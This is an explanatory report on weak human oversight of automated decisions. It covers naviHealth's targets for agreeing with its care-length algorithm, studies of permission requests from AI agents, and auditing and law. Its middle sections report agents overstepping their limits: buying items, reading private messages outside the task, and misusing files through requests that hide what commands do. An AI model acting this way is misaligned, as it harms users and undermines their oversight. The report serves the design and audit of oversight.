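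naviHealth, a company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth that manages nursing-home care for people with private Medicare plans, reportedly set its case managers a target for agreeing with its algorithm. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) explains that the algorithm, nH Predict, matches a patient with similar ones among six million records and predicts how long the patient will need to stay. Ars Technica reports that naviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep stays within 3% of the predicted days, and narrowed this to 1% in 2023. Case managers who missed the target could face discipline or dismissal. One said the company fired her for missing it and for falling behind on paperwork.

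Applied to a single patient, the 1% target leaves almost no room for judgment. Ross and Herman describe a patient named Walter, for whom the algorithm predicted a stay of 16.6 days, and 1% of that is four hours. STAT's *Denied by AI* calls it an overall target, which would allow one patient to stay longer if others left early. But a manager with 50 patients like Walter would have only about eight spare days in total, so one patient who needed nine more days would break the target.

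A naviHealth spokesperson told KFF Health News that the predictions "are estimates only" and that the company does not use the algorithm to decide coverage. But a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate when arguing that Walter no longer qualified for coverage.

naviHealth's case managers may have disagreed with many of the algorithm's predictions and followed them to keep their jobs. An auditor who saw only the lengths of stay might conclude instead that they had stopped thinking. Retraining or replacing them would not help, because whoever did the job would have the same target. An auditor can check whether decisions moved closer to the predictions just after the target changed, and have people without a target decide some of the same cases.

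### Why people keep approving AI agents' requests

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people control an agent better if they set rules in advance. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which exceeded its assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

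One group decided whether to approve each action. In the second group, an AI model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | AI screens actions first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
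| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching requests approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| All overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The participants who set their own rules blocked the fewest overreaching actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions the agent carried out in this group. Participants in all three groups still reported feeling in control, so asking reviewers whether they do would be a poor audit.

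The 67% approval rate is not directly comparable with the other two, because people who had chosen "never" for a type of action didn't receive those requests. Yan also assigned some later recruits directly to this group instead of at random. An action outside the task can also be welcome. In this group, 31 participants were asked whether the agent could call the airport to confirm a flight. All of them agreed, and many may have been glad of the help.

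Participants who decided on every action spent about 8 seconds on each. They allowed 94% of the actions the task required, compared with 40% of the overreaching ones, so they were not approving everything blindly. Eight seconds is enough to read a short description of one action, but it would be far too little for an insurance file.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle agents' permission requests, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, mainly because the requests had become familiar. Interviewees also mentioned the number of requests, the delay each one causes, and the safety of isolated environments, where an agent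 can do little damage. The true share of careless approvals may be higher, since people may not notice or admit their own habits.

Some of these approvals reflect sensible choices about where to focus attention. About 77% of respondents said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write or delete files or gain greater privileges. Salerno and colleagues cite a 93% approval rate for Claude Code's requests, slightly below Anthropic's own figure of 97%. Neither rate shows whether users stop dangerous commands.

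Sometimes careful reading would not help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents that misused files or could have done so. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request didn't reveal what the command would do; some reports involved both. For example, a request to run an ordinary setup script doesn't show the instructions inside the script. These cases show that a log must distinguish a person's decision from an automatic approval, and must store what the person saw. We can't use them to estimate how often review fails, because people rarely report approvals that caused no trouble.

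### What a written reason can show

A written reason is useful evidence if it contains a relevant fact that the reviewer could have found only in the documents. "I agree with the recommendation" doesn't show that anyone read them, but "The plumber's invoice describes a clean break, with no sign of long-term damp" suggests that someone looked at the invoice, provided the AI's summary didn't mention those details.

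A specific reason can still be a bad one. The second Cigna doctor refused to cover the vitamin D test without proof of an earlier deficiency, which made little sense because the test is what would detect one. Reviewers may also decide first and look for a justification afterwards, so the reason they write may not describe how they reached the decision.

Reviewers may not write their reasons themselves. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a 404 Media report that several contractors OpenAI paid to grade AI answers lost their jobs for having AI do the work. A claims reviewer could likewise ask a chatbot for a convincing reason to approve a claim she hasn't read.

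Some systems, such as the Home Office's IPIC tool, require a reason only for rejections. These reasons help developers learn about possible AI errors, but they make rejecting a recommendation slower than accepting it. If reviewing a claim takes four minutes and writing a reason takes another five, a reviewer with a speed target may accept recommendations she doubts.

Requiring a reason for every acceptance would remove this imbalance, but at two minutes each it would take about 80 hours per reviewer per year, and most reviewers would soon start pasting in stock phrases. The insurer could instead request reasons for a random 5% of acceptances and rejections, which would take about four hours. The request should appear only after the reviewer has submitted her decision, so she can't give the selected claims extra care. A factual question, such as "When did the plumber first visit?", would be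 harder to answer with a stock phrase.

### How reviewers learn to satisfy the measure

Review times and other easily collected signals work best before anyone has a reason to manipulate them. If the insurer announces that it will investigate reviews shorter than three minutes, a hurried reviewer can open a file, answer her email and click "approve" after three minutes and five seconds. An auditor may notice an unusual number of reviews just above the limit, but a reviewer who varies her waiting times would be harder to spot.

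A minimum override rate does more damage. Suppose the insurer requires every reviewer to reject at least 2% of recommendations, and a rubber-stamper complies by rejecting 50 at random. On average, only one of those 50 would be wrong, so she would add 49 mistakes while her override rate looked normal.

Planted errors can show whether a signal still works. Suppose that before the announcement, reviewers caught 70% of planted errors in reviews longer than three minutes and 10% in shorter ones. Afterwards, nearly all reviews are longer than three minutes, but the catch rate in them is 45%. If nothing else has changed, about 40% of these longer reviews are probably short ones with added waiting:

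share of disguised short reviews = (70 − 45) / (70 − 10) = 42%

The insurer can reduce the incentive to cheat by using review times, openings and override rates only to choose files for re-checking, not to set bonuses or rankings. It should still tell reviewers what it records, but it needn't publish the exact thresholds.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override their output. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but McClune reports that most global companies now have until December 2027 to comply. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes decisions about public benefits and asylum, and risk assessment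 and pricing for life and health insurance. It doesn't include home insurance claims, so the duties probably wouldn't apply to the insurer's system.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Guidelines from the European data protection authorities say an organisation can't avoid this rule by adding a token human reviewer. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it.

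In the United States, the rules depend on the state and the type of decision. California allows only a licensed physician or another competent, licensed health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. The judge in the Cigna case found that the patients had adequately alleged a violation. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that medical directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have trouble complying with the state's requirements.

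None of these laws sets a minimum review time or override rate. An organisation could use its reviewers' results on planted errors to show that they are competent, and could check how often managers let reviewers' rejections stand to show that they have authority. The log of opened documents can show that a reviewer did not consider all the relevant data. To use the log as proof that she did, the organisation would need to show that reviewers who open the documents catch more errors.
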